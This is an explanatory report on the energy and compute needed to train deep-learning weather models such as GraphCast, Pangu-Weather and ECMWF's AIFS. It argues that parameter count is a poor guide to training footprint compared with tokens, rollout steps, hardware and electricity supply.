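# The energy and compute cost of training deep-learning weather models, and the role of parameter count

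## What a data-driven weather model is and what training it consumes

A data-driven weather model is a neural network that learns to forecast the weather from records of past weather. Older, physics-based models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of atmospheric motion on it, usually on a supercomputer. Instead of these equations, a data-driven model uses layers of simple arithmetic that depend on millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer sets the parameters by trial and correction on several decades of weather records. This can occupy dozens or hundreds of specialised chips for days or weeks, and the chips draw electricity throughout. Producing a forecast with the trained network, known as inference, takes about a minute or less on a single chip.

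### The forecasting task

The network takes in a description of the whole atmosphere at one moment, called a state. Most leading models use a 0.25-degree grid, which has 721 rows from pole to pole and 1,440 columns around the globe. This gives 1,038,240 points, about 28 kilometres apart at the equator. For each point, the state lists temperature, wind and humidity at a series of heights, and surface quantities such as sea-level pressure and the temperature two metres above the ground. Meteorologists express height as air pressure in hectopascals (hPa), so 1000 hPa is near the ground and 50 hPa is in the stratosphere.

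Modellers choose how many quantities to include, and this choice considerably changes the size of the problem. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes Google DeepMind's model of that name, which uses six variables at each of 37 pressure levels and five at the surface, for a total of 227 values per point and about 236 million per state. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) uses only 71 values per point, or about 74 million per state. The larger state does not clearly improve forecasts. Clare (2026) notes in the lecture slides *Data-driven weather forecasting* that the 37-level GraphCast is no more skilful than a version with 13 levels.

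GraphCast takes two states as input, the present one and the one from six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. For longer forecasts, each output is fed back in as input, a procedure called rollout, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 passes through the network. Each pass starts from a slightly wrong state, so errors build up. To limit this, Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Pangu-Weather*, which describes Huawei's model, trained separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. A seven-day forecast then takes seven passes instead of the 28 that a six-hour network needs, but this approach requires training four networks instead of one.

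### ERA5, the training data

Reanalysis is a gridded record of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, since nobody has measured the atmosphere directly at a million points and dozens of heights. The standard reanalysis is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre. ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), is the usual benchmark for other weather models. According to ECMWF, every 12 hours the computer takes a short forecast from the physics-based model and corrects it with new observations. The result, called the analysis, is a best estimate of the state of the atmosphere. Reanalysis repeats this process over past decades, without the time pressure of live forecasting. ERA5 covers every hour since January 1940, on a 31-kilometre grid with 137 levels up to a height of 80 kilometres.

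Most modellers use training data that starts in 1979. Subramanian and colleagues put the number of hourly states from 1979 to 2022 at around 350,000, which is slightly low, since those 44 years contain about 386,000 hours. They trained on the years through 2016, about 333,000 states, and held out 2017 and 2020 to check the network on data not used in training.

ERA5 has weaknesses as training data. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023), in *WeatherBench 2*, a public benchmark for weather models, warn that its precipitation sometimes differs greatly from rain-gauge measurements. Producing ERA5 also took a lot of computing. Clare's slides give the total as 15 billion of the units in which ECMWF bills computer time, against 180,000 for one physics-based forecast, so ERA5 used as much computing as about 83,000 forecasts. No developer counts this as part of a model's training, which seems fair because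 the dataset has hundreds of other uses, but the low computing needs of data-driven forecasting do depend on it.

### Training and inference

Bi and colleagues define a parameter as "a learnable value in deep networks". Most parameters are weights. The network multiplies a number from one layer by a weight, adds up many such products and passes the sum on. GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters, and Pangu-Weather has about 256 million across its networks. Researchers write the number of parameters as N.

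The parameters start as random numbers, so the first forecasts are noise. The computer gives the network a past state from ERA5, and the network predicts the state six hours later. The computer compares this prediction with the ERA5 state for that hour and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the loss, which is most often the average squared error. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each of these steps uses a small batch of states, commonly 16 or 32. One pass through all the training data is an epoch, and training usually runs for several. For the current version of its ensemble model, ECMWF lists 300,000 steps with a batch of 16, which makes 4.8 million predictions.

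A network trained this way forecasts well six hours ahead but less well ten days ahead, because it has never trained on inputs that contain its own errors. Developers therefore add a second stage, in which the network makes several forecasts in a row, each starting from the last, before the loss is calculated. GraphCast's training increased the number of steps from one to 12, which covers three days. A third stage, fine-tuning, continues training on a smaller, more recent dataset.

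Inference avoids nearly all of this. The parameters stay fixed, there is no backward calculation, and the network runs just once per forecast step. Lam and colleagues report producing a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's TPU chips. The forecast still needs a starting state, which weather centres take from the physics-based system's analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an exception, an experimental model that works directly from observations.

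This dependence adds to the compute that training requires. ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system in May 2026, which changed the character of the analysis. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the old version of ECMWF's data-driven model made errors in two-metre temperature up to 20% larger when it started from the new analysis. Fine-tuning on samples of the new analysis removed most of this increase. For the ensemble version, this took 7,900 steps, compared with 300,000 in the original training. A given version of a model is trained only once, but a model in regular service will need further training.

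### Three kinds of network

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, cuts the global grid into patches, or tokens, and updates each one by weighing information from other patches. Subramanian and colleagues used patches of four points by four, which gives 64,800 tokens. Pangu-Weather is also a transformer. A graph network represents the globe as linked nodes and updates each one using the nodes it is linked to. GraphCast does this on a mesh of 40,962 nodes with both short and long links. A Fourier operator breaks each weather map into waves of different lengths and computes partly on the waves and partly on the map. The best-known example is Nvidia's FourCastNet.

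Some models combine architectures. ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) uses graph networks to encode the input and decode the output, with a transformer in between (*AIFS*, 2024). Clare judges that transformers and graph networks reach about the same skill, and that Fourier operators are slightly behind for no clear reason. Clare also thinks transformers and Fourier operators seem to need less training than graph networks. If so, architecture affects the electricity used in training in a way that parameter count doesn't capture.

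### Units

The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training a weather model takes roughly 10<sup>19</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPs in total, and sometimes more. Chip makers quote speeds in FLOPs per second. Another unit is the device-hour, which is one hour's use of one accelerator chip (a GPU or TPU).

Utilisation, the arithmetic a chip actually performs as a share of its theoretical maximum, links FLOPs to device-hours. The largest run by Subramanian and colleagues used 64 GPUs for about 3.3 days, or roughly 5,000 device-hours, and performed 2.25 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPs, about 40% of the theoretical maximum. At 20% utilisation, the same arithmetic would have taken twice as many device-hours.

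Energy is measured in kilowatt-hours. A device that draws 500 watts uses one kilowatt-hour in two hours. Emissions are measured in grams or kilograms of CO<sub>2</sub> equivalent, the mass of carbon dioxide that would warm the climate as much as the actual mixture of greenhouse gases. Multiplying the energy used by the carbon intensity of the electricity, in grams per kilowatt-hour, gives the emissions. If training a model takes 1,000 kilowatt-hours, it causes 400 kilograms of emissions on a grid at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, but the same model causes only 40 kilograms on a grid at 40 grams per kilowatt-hour.

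### Measuring skill

To ask whether a larger model is worth its energy one needs a measure of how well it forecasts. The usual one is the root-mean-square error (RMSE) at a given lead time, the interval between the start of the forecast and the moment it describes. In the form that Rasp and colleagues use, for lead time *l*,

$$\mathrm{RMSE}_l=\sqrt{\frac{1}{TIJ}\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i\,\left(f_{t,l,i,j}-o_{t,i,j}\right)^2}$$

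where *f* is the forecast, *o* the value in the reference data, *t* runs over *T* dates, and *i* and *j* run over the *I* rows and *J* columns of the grid. The weight *w* allows for the fact that grid cells near the poles cover less ground. Lower is better.

The quantity researchers quote most is geopotential height at 500 hPa (Z500), the height at which air pressure has fallen to 500 hPa, about five and a half kilometres up. Its highs and lows trace the large-scale pressure pattern that steers weather outside the tropics. Papers often give geopotential instead, in m²/s², and dividing by 9.81 converts it to height in metres. For five-day forecasts, Bi and colleagues report an error of 296.7 m²/s² for Pangu-Weather and 333.7 m²/s² for ECMWF's physics-based system, or about 30 metres against 34.

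A low error can make a model look better than it is. A forecast that puts a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place adds to the RMSE twice, once where it predicted the storm and once where the storm occurred. A blurrier forecast adds less, so training on squared error pushes networks towards blurrier forecasts as the lead time grows. Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, found that Pangu-Weather's forecasts lose detail finer than about 500 to 700 kilometres, despite the 0.25-degree grid. In a forecast of Typhoon Doksuri five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather predicted a central pressure of 986 hPa, compared with 957 hPa in the physics-based model and 944 hPa in the real storm.

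Smoothing explains only part of the advantage. Lam and colleagues blurred both GraphCast and the physics-based forecasts by the amount that minimized each one's error, and GraphCast still had the lower error on 88.0% of 1,380 combinations of variable, level and lead time, compared with 90.3% before blurring. Z500 error is a reasonable guide to large-scale skill but a poor guide to the strength of storms. Researchers evaluate an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows how uncertain the outlook is, with the continuous ranked probability score, which also measures whether the spread among the forecasts is right.

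### Use in late 2026

Data-driven models are now part of routine forecasting, mostly alongside physics-based ones. ECMWF's AIFS has been operational since 25 February 2025 (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026, *AIFS Single 1.1.0*). ECMWF added an ensemble of 51 forecasts that July (ECMWF, 2025) and upgraded both versions on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). The ensemble runs four times a day and reaches 15 days ahead.

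On the same date, ECMWF stopped its live runs of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FourCastNet and Microsoft's Aurora. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) describes them as increasingly out of date and points to newer models from the German and Canadian weather services, among others. Much of the published evidence on the energy and compute used in training concerns these retired models.

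In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced three forecasting systems in December 2025. One combines a data-driven ensemble with a physics-based one. It outperformed either ensemble alone in early tests, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that NOAA built its main model by fine-tuning one from Google DeepMind instead of training from scratch, so two institutions draw on a single large training run. More recently, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead, and its *Forecast-in-a-Box* (2026) announced a pilot that runs forecasts on desktop-like machines.

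### Parameters and footprint

More parameters should mean more arithmetic, and Bonavita observed in 2023 that a weather model with a large number of them can require a lot of compute to train. But a model with more parameters may not always have a larger footprint. Subramanian and colleagues estimate that GraphCast, with about 37 million parameters, took around 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPs to train, while their own transformer, with 204 million, roughly matched its accuracy using less than a tenth of that. Where a larger model does forecast better, it is still an open question whether the extra skill is worth the extra energy.

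## Energy estimates for deep learning in general, and why attention fixed on parameter count

Concern about the energy used to train neural networks began with language models, which grew quickly in the late 2010s. Weather modellers adopted both the concern and the habit of expressing it in parameter counts, although the early estimates already gave reasons to doubt that parameter count was a good guide to energy use.

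### The 2019 estimate

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, made the first widely read estimate of training energy, using models for natural language processing (NLP). They trained several language models for at most a day each, mostly on a single GPU, and sampled the processors' power draw. They then multiplied this power by the training times and numbers of chips reported in the developers' own papers. They added 58% for cooling and other overheads, which was the average for data centres in 2018, and converted the total to emissions at the US average of 0.954 pounds of CO<sub>2</sub> equivalent per kilowatt-hour. The estimate therefore combined measured power with assumptions about the length of the run and the type of data centre.

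Most of the estimates in the paper that started the debate were small. Training the larger version of the Transformer, with 213 million parameters, used 201 kilowatt-hours and caused 192 pounds (87 kilograms) of emissions. The version of Google's BERT in the study had about half as many parameters, 110 million, but used 1,507 kilowatt-hours, more than seven times as much energy. BERT trained on 64 GPUs for 79 hours, while the Transformer trained on eight older GPUs for 84 hours.

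The famous emissions estimate of 626,155 pounds, or 284 metric tons, was for a neural architecture search, in which a program trains many candidate networks to find a better design. Google researchers had run such a search to improve the Transformer and reported 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues calculated how long this would take on eight GPUs at the speed of the larger Transformer. Their estimate covers the equivalent of about 3,260 complete training runs. An average car emits 126,000 pounds over its lifetime, including fuel, so the search seemed to emit as much as five cars.

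Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, trace how the number spread. One of the 2019 authors posted the table of results on social media, and outlets including MIT Technology Review and Forbes reported it as the cost of training a single AI model. The mistake was easy to make because the table listed the search under the heading "Training one model (GPU)". In April 2025, 9 of the 100 news articles that Luccioni and colleagues examined still repeated the claim. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also gives the comparison with cars, but correctly attributes it to an architecture search.

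Another finding from 2019 got less attention but has held up better. Strubell and colleagues checked the logs for one of their own language-processing models and found 4,789 training jobs over 172 days, which used 27 years of GPU time. One training run caused 39 pounds of emissions, and the whole project caused 78,468 pounds. The gap between a single run and the whole project is smaller at companies that train very large models, but it still exists. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (Dainelli, Mozaffari and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024.

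### Google's correction

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, recalculated the search's energy use and emissions from Google's internal records. The search ran on 200 TPU chips for 6.8 days and used 7.5 megawatt-hours. It caused 3.2 tons of emissions, about 1/88 of the 2019 estimate.

Most of the difference came from a misunderstanding about the method. The Google researchers had tested their candidate networks on a small substitute task and scaled up only the best ones. Their paper did not make this obvious, and Strubell and colleagues assumed full-size training throughout, which made their estimate of the computation 18.7 times too high. The remaining factor of about five came from the equipment. The 2019 estimate assumed older GPUs that Nvidia had not designed for machine learning, and a data centre with 58% energy overhead,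 whereas Google's had 10%. The carbon intensity of the electricity made almost no difference, since it was 431 grams per kilowatt-hour at Google's data centre and the 2019 paper used the US average of 433.

The correction applies only to the search. For an ordinary run of the larger Transformer on the same GPUs, Patterson and colleagues arrived at 316 kilowatt-hours, more than 50% higher than the 2019 figure, apparently because they counted the power of the whole server, including fans and network equipment. Training the improved network that the search had found caused only 2.4 kilograms of emissions, so anyone who took the five-car figure as the emissions from training that network was wrong by a factor of about 120,000. When Google used the improved design to train a chatbot called Meena, it avoided 48.5 tons of emissions, 15 times what the search had caused.

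Google had an obvious interest in a low estimate, and outsiders cannot check its power records. But anyone can confirm the point about the substitute task in the original paper, and Emma Strubell herself commented on the draft of the correction. The episode mainly shows how hard it is to estimate energy use from published details after the fact.

### The forecast of a plateau

A year later, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, predicted that total emissions from training would level off and then fall before the end of the decade if the whole field adopted four practices. These were efficient model designs, which they credited with cutting computation by a factor of 5 to 10; chips built for machine learning, which do 2 to 5 times as much work per watt; cloud data centres, which cut energy use by a factor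 of 1.4 to 2; and locations with clean electricity, which cut emissions by a factor of 5 to 10.

As evidence, they reported that machine learning used 10 to 15% of Google's energy in a sample week in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021. This is weaker support than it seems, because Google's total consumption rose from 12.2 terawatt-hours in 2019 to 15.4 in 2020 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), so a constant share would have meant about a quarter more energy for machine learning in one year.

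Training emissions show no sign of levelling off so far. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, estimated the training emissions of 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The annual total rose from about 450 tons in 2020–21 to more than 40,000 tons in 2024–25. They selected models by downloads as of August 2025, which probably favours recent ones, and had to estimate most of the values. Still, only a very large bias could produce a ninety-fold increase.

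Individual models have grown too. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) used 1,287 megawatt-hours and caused 552 tons of emissions. Luccioni and colleagues list 3,500 megawatt-hours for Meta's Llama 4 Scout (2025) and 8,930 tons for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024). Meta's emissions figure for Llama 3.1 would correspond to about 21,000 megawatt-hours at the US average carbon intensity for 2020. For GPT-4, *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) cites an outside estimate of 7,200 megawatt-hours and 3,088 tons. Developers have not disclosed the full training energy of several more recent leading models. Training a large language model now causes far more emissions than the five-car figure, even though that figure was far too high for the search it described.

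Official figures cover data centres as a whole, combining training, inference and ordinary computing, so they cannot be used to work out how the energy used for training alone has changed. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects that they will use about 950 in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity (IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). Their demand rose by 17% in 2025, while global electricity demand rose by 3% (IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*). The trade publication Enlit World reports from the same analysis that demand from AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. A training run of 21,000 megawatt-hours would be 0.004% of the 2025 data-centre total.

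The IEA estimates that the power needed per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to Enlit World. But more people are using AI, and for more demanding tasks, and this growth has outweighed the savings.

### From parameters to footprint

One argument for using parameter count as a guide is that an ordinary network uses every parameter in the calculation for every training example. With a fixed amount of data, training compute therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, N (the next section gives the formula). *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* extends this to energy. Meta's Llama 2 models, which share a design and a training dataset, fit the rule well. Meta's figures, reproduced by Wang and colleagues, show emissions of 31, 62 and 291 tons for the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so the largest model caused about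 nine times the emissions of the smallest with ten times the parameters.

Larger models also need more data to reach their potential, so developers usually train them for longer, and the footprint grows faster than the model. Across the models with enough information, Wang and colleagues found that emissions *E* rise with parameter count roughly as

$$E \propto N^{1.45}$$

which means that doubling the parameters multiplies emissions by about 2.7. This part of the argument carries over less well to weather forecasting, where nearly everyone trains on the same few decades of ERA5. A modeller with a larger network can pass through the data more often, but cannot download another century of it.

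A model's memory needs also add to the energy used in training. In a common training set-up, each parameter takes about 16 bytes, because the chips also store the latest correction to it and running averages of earlier ones. At that rate, a model the size of GPT-3 needs about 2.8 terabytes, so developers have to spread it over dozens of chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The chips use energy to exchange data and sometimes sit idle until the data arrives.

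A larger model also uses more energy per query. In measurements that Luccioni and colleagues collected, a thousand text-generation queries took 19 watt-hours of GPU energy with Google's Gemma 7B and 1,720 with Llama 3 70B. Llama used about 90 times the energy with ten times the parameters, so something besides size must have differed, perhaps the length of the answers. Energy use also depends on the task. One model with 11 billion parameters used 28 watt-hours per thousand queries to classify texts and 178 to find answers in them.

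A more practical reason for the focus on parameters is that developers publish the number, and anyone can count the parameters of a model that is free to download. Of the 5,227 models in the Hugging Face study, only 15 came with a figure for electricity, 179 with a training time and 292 with emissions. Wang and colleagues could not work out the training compute for about half of the entries they collected, so they estimated emissions from parameter count or, failing that, from the average of similar models. Disclosure has also become worse. According to Luccioni and colleagues, the share of notable AI models with direct information on energy or emissions peaked at 10% in 2022, and by early 2025 most came with no information that an outsider could use to estimate their impact. Some companies now keep even the parameter count secret.

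### Where the link breaks

Training energy can be only loosely related to parameter count, as the figures Patterson and colleagues published in 2021 show. The models appear here in order of size.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Share active per token | Training compute (FLOPs) | Training energy (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | 2.6 | 100% | 1.12 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 232 |
| T5 | 11 | 100% | 4.05 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 86 |
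| GPT-3 | 175 | 100% | 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1,287 |
| GShard | 619 | 0.25% | 1.33 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 24 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,500 | 0.10% | 8.22 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 179 |

GShard has three and a half times as many parameters as GPT-3 but took about a fiftieth of the energy to train. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. GShard translates text, while GPT-3 is a general language model, so Google's GLaM is a better comparison. GLaM has seven times as many parameters as GPT-3, of which at most 8% are active for any token. Patterson and colleagues reported in 2022 that it beat GPT-3 on quality with 2.8 times less training energy, though newer chips account for part of the saving.

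Counting only the active parameters removes much of the error, and Wang and colleagues do this in their estimates. They also add 50% for the work of routing tokens between sub-networks, which are often on different chips.

A small model can use more energy in training than a larger one if it is trained for longer. Meena used almost three times as much energy as T5 with less than a quarter of the parameters. Patterson and colleagues attribute T5's low compute partly to its developers stopping when the accuracy was good enough, instead of pushing for the best possible result. Training length also matters between models of the same size. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta trained on far more text than the Llama 2 version of that size, caused 1,900 tons of emissions, compared with 291 for Llama 2. Developers often train small models for longer on purpose, because a small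 model takes less compute to run afterwards.

The energy and emissions from training a model also depend on the hardware and the electricity supply. Training the larger Transformer takes 1.61 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs on any machine, but Patterson and colleagues put the energy at 316 kilowatt-hours on GPUs in an average US data centre and 40 on Google's TPUs in Iowa. Emissions vary still more. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, has 176 billion parameters, practically the same number as GPT-3. In the figures that Luccioni and colleagues collected, training BLOOM took 520 megawatt-hours and caused 30 tons of emissions, while GPT-3 took two and a half times as much energy and caused 18 times the emissions. That works out at about 58 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour for BLOOM, against 429 for GPT-3.

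Parameter count is a reasonable guide within one family of models, when the developer uses the same data, similar chips and the same power supply. Ranking models from different families by parameter count can put them in the wrong order.

### Red AI, Green AI and the choice of measure

In *Green AI* (2020), Schwartz and colleagues introduced two terms that the debate adopted: "Red AI" for research that pursues accuracy with little regard for the computing it takes, and "Green AI" for research that treats efficiency as a goal alongside accuracy. They were concerned partly because expensive experiments shut out researchers without large budgets. Because energy use is hard to measure and depends on the machine, they recommended that papers report the number of FLOPs.

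Patterson and colleagues objected in 2022 that FLOPs can be a poor guide to energy. Fetching data from a chip's main memory takes about 6,000 times as much energy as a single 16-bit operation, so a program that does little arithmetic but moves a lot of data can use a lot of energy. They cite an automated search at Google that found networks that ran faster despite using 2.4 times as many FLOPs. Machine learning accounted for 70 to 80% of Google's FLOPs but no more than 15% of its energy use.

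In *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021), Dehghani and colleagues argued more broadly against relying on any single number, because parameter count, FLOPs and speed can each rank the same networks differently. Sharing one set of weights across several layers reduces a network's parameter count but not its arithmetic. A mixture of experts has many parameters but requires comparatively little arithmetic. A deep, narrow network can be slower than a shallow, wide one with the same FLOPs, because layers run one after another. They recommended reporting several measures together. Their warning about reused weights is especially relevant to weather models, which apply the same weights across the globe and so can require a great deal of arithmetic even with few parameters.

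FLOPs are still useful for rough comparisons. Wang and colleagues found that, after allowing for the type of chip and the electricity supply, emissions rise roughly as compute to the power of 0.83 over a very wide range of model sizes. A thousandfold difference in FLOPs therefore almost certainly means a large difference in energy, though a twofold difference may not mean any difference at all.

### How weather papers took over the worry

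*Modernizing CNN-based Weather Forecast Model Towards Higher Computational Efficiency* (Cheon, Goo and colleagues, 2025) closely follows the language-model argument. It presents KAI-α, a small weather model with about 7 million parameters. Its introduction notes that other data-driven weather models have from tens of millions to over a billion parameters, then states, "These extensive parameter counts lead to high computational demands". It gives no measurement to support this claim.

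Cheon and colleagues' own experiments suggest a cause other than parameter count. When they changed the design to keep the weather grid at its original resolution throughout the network, the computation rose from 10.8 to 156.7 billion FLOPs. GraphCast also does not fit their argument, because it has few parameters but takes a lot of compute to train.

Dainelli and colleagues at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center also begin with growing parameter counts, and apply the distinction between Red and Green AI to models of the atmosphere and oceans. They then list choices that directly affect computing time in this field: the area a model covers, the length of the record, the resolution and the variables. A modeller can change most of these without adding many parameters.

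Language models also differ in scale. Training GPT-3 took about 140 times as many FLOPs as the largest weather-model run by Subramanian and colleagues, and language models have grown a great deal since. But weather modellers share the problem of missing data. Dainelli and colleagues cite a survey of twelve leading weather and climate models that found no training compute figure for three and a figure for only the final run for the other nine.

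## How parameter count enters training compute

When developers do not publish a model's training compute, outsiders usually estimate it with a short formula that has three factors, one of which is parameter count. The formula works well for ordinary transformers, including those that forecast the weather. It works badly for several other weather models, which do far more or far less arithmetic per parameter than the formula implies.

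### Six operations per parameter

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the network's width, *w*. Nearly all the parameters are entries in matrices that turn one such list into another. To apply a matrix, the chip multiplies each entry by a number from the list and adds the product to a running total. Each parameter therefore requires two operations per token, so a forward pass, which produces the forecast, takes about 2N FLOPs per token for a network with N parameters.

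The backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, costs twice as much. Suppose a layer computes *Y = XW*, where *X* holds the numbers coming in and *W* the weights. If *L* is the loss, the chip has to calculate two derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=X^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial X}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}\,W^{\top}$$

It uses ∂L/∂W to adjust the layer's own weights, and passes ∂L/∂X back to the previous layer, which needs it for the same calculation. Each derivative takes a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one, so the backward pass adds four operations per parameter. *CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open language model for code, gives this derivation in brief, and How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, goes through it matrix by matrix.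 The total is six operations per parameter per token, or

$$C = 6 \times N \times T \times S$$

where *C* is the training compute in FLOPs, *T* the number of tokens in a sample and *S* the number of samples the network processes in training, counting repeats.

The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which also gives a shortcut for estimating N, the parameter count. A standard transformer layer has four *w* × *w* matrices for attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, and two *w* × 4*w* matrices that process each token separately. Each layer therefore has 12*w*² parameters, and a network with *d* layers has about 12*dw*².

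The research group Epoch AI lists exceptions to the two-to-one ratio between the backward and forward passes. The first layer has a ratio of one to one because it has no earlier layer to pass gradients to. When batches are very small, updating the weights takes a significant share of the work, and the ratio can reach three to one. The small-batch exception hardly matters for weather models, because each sample contains so many tokens. With 64,800 tokens per sample and 16 samples per step, each parameter takes part in about 6.2 million operations for every update.

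### A worked example

Subramanian and colleagues deliberately used a plain transformer, which makes their model a good test of the rule. The model drops one row of the grid and divides the rest into four-by-four patches, giving 180 × 360 = 64,800 tokens. Each token contains all 71 weather variables at the 16 points of its patch. The calculations for their two largest runs follow.

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
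|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 385 million | 1.24 billion |
| Training steps, 16 samples each | 122,000 | 288,000 |
| Samples processed (S) | 1.95 million | 4.61 million |
| Tokens processed (T × S) | 1.26 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 2.99 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Compute by the rule | 2.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Compute reported | 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2.25 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

The rule's estimates are within 3% of both reported compute budgets. The larger model has 3.2 times as many parameters as the smaller one but took about 7.5 times the compute, because it also trained on 2.4 times as many samples. The number of passes through the training data, which can't be inferred from parameter count, was about 14 for the larger model and six for the smaller one.

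The small shortfall comes mainly from attention. When the network compares tokens with each other, it multiplies tokens by tokens instead of by parameters, so the rule leaves this work out. If a network of width *w* compares each token with *A* others, attention in this design adds *A*/(6*w*) of the rest of the arithmetic. (How To Scale Your Model gives *A*/(8*w*) for the slightly larger layers of recent language models.) The 1.24-billion-parameter model has a width of 1,792. If it compared every token with all 64,800, attention would take six times as much arithmetic as everything else, and the rule would miss most of the work. Subramanian and colleagues avoided this by comparing tokens only within windows of 9 by 18, or 162 tokens, and shifting the windows from layer to layer so that information can spread across the globe. Attention then adds 1.5%, about the size of the gap in the table.

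### Patch size and resolution

Halving the side of a patch from four grid points to two quadruples the number of tokens to 259,200. Training compute rises at least fourfold, but the number of parameters hardly changes. In a model of about 200 million parameters, it falls by nearly 1% because the matrices that read and write the patches become smaller. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of five leading designs. They approximate the training compute of transformers as C ≈ 6ND/p², where *N* is the number of parameters, *p* is the side of a patch and *D* is the amount of data before the network divides it into patches.

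Subramanian and colleagues instead tested patch size by holding the arithmetic roughly constant and letting the parameter count vary. They trained each model for 20,000 steps. The table shows the best model for each patch size and its mean squared error on held-out data, calculated on standardised variables.

| Patch side (grid points) | Tokens per sample | Parameters (millions) | Forward pass, one sample (trillion FLOPs) | Error |
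|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 259,200 | 32 | 21.4 | 0.0083 |
| 4 | 64,800 | 158 | 21.2 | 0.0074 |
| 8 | 16,200 | 638 | 20.8 | 0.0081 |

The models with the smallest and largest patches took about the same compute to train and reached about the same accuracy, although one has 20 times as many parameters as the other. Comparing their footprints by parameter count would therefore be wrong by a factor of 20. This is the cleanest evidence available on how parameter count relates to training compute, because the models had the same data, design and number of steps.

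A finer grid, like smaller patches, increases training compute without adding parameters to a transformer's main layers. ECMWF's physics-based forecasts use a 0.1-degree grid, which has 6.25 times as many points as ERA5's 0.25-degree grid. A transformer with the same patch size would need 6.25 times as many tokens to cover the finer grid, and so about 6.25 times the training compute for the same number of samples.

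### Variables and levels

Adding weather variables may require very little extra training compute. In the design of Subramanian and colleagues, the number of variables affects the size of only two matrices, the one that turns a patch into a token and the one that turns the token back into a patch. In their 204-million-parameter model, these matrices hold just over 1% of the parameters, so doubling the number of variables would add only about 1% to both the parameters and the arithmetic, though the chips would have to load twice as much data.

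How much computation extra pressure levels add depends on how the network handles height. Microsoft's Aurora compresses the atmosphere into four layers, however many levels go in, according to *Geospatial Diffusion-based Evolution Synthesis (GeoDES) for Augmentation of Location-Sparse Phenomena* (2026). Each layer has 64,800 tokens, so the total is 259,200 whether the data has 13 levels or 37, and extra levels add computation only in the encoder. Pangu-Weather treats height as a third dimension and puts two neighbouring levels into each patch. Its 13 levels become seven layers of tokens, and the surface makes an eighth. Using all 37 ERA5 levels would produce 20 layers in total, and the main part of the network would need two and a half times the arithmetic. Bi and colleagues used 13 levels to save computation.

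### Rollout during training

In rollout training, the network runs forward once for each forecast step, and the error is then backpropagated through all of those runs. A rollout of *k* steps therefore takes about *k* times as much compute per sample as a single step. Every step uses the same weights, so the parameter count N stays the same.

Multi-step rollouts can make a short final stage account for a large share of training compute. GraphCast's developers trained it with 300,000 single-step updates, then 11,000 more with rollouts that grew from two steps to 12. Subramanian and colleagues calculate that those 11,000 updates took as much compute as 77,000 single-step updates, so rollout training made up 3.5% of the updates but about 20% of the compute. For their own 204-million-parameter model, using eight-step rollouts in the last 5% of training raised the total from 6 × 10<sup>19</sup>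 to 8.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs.

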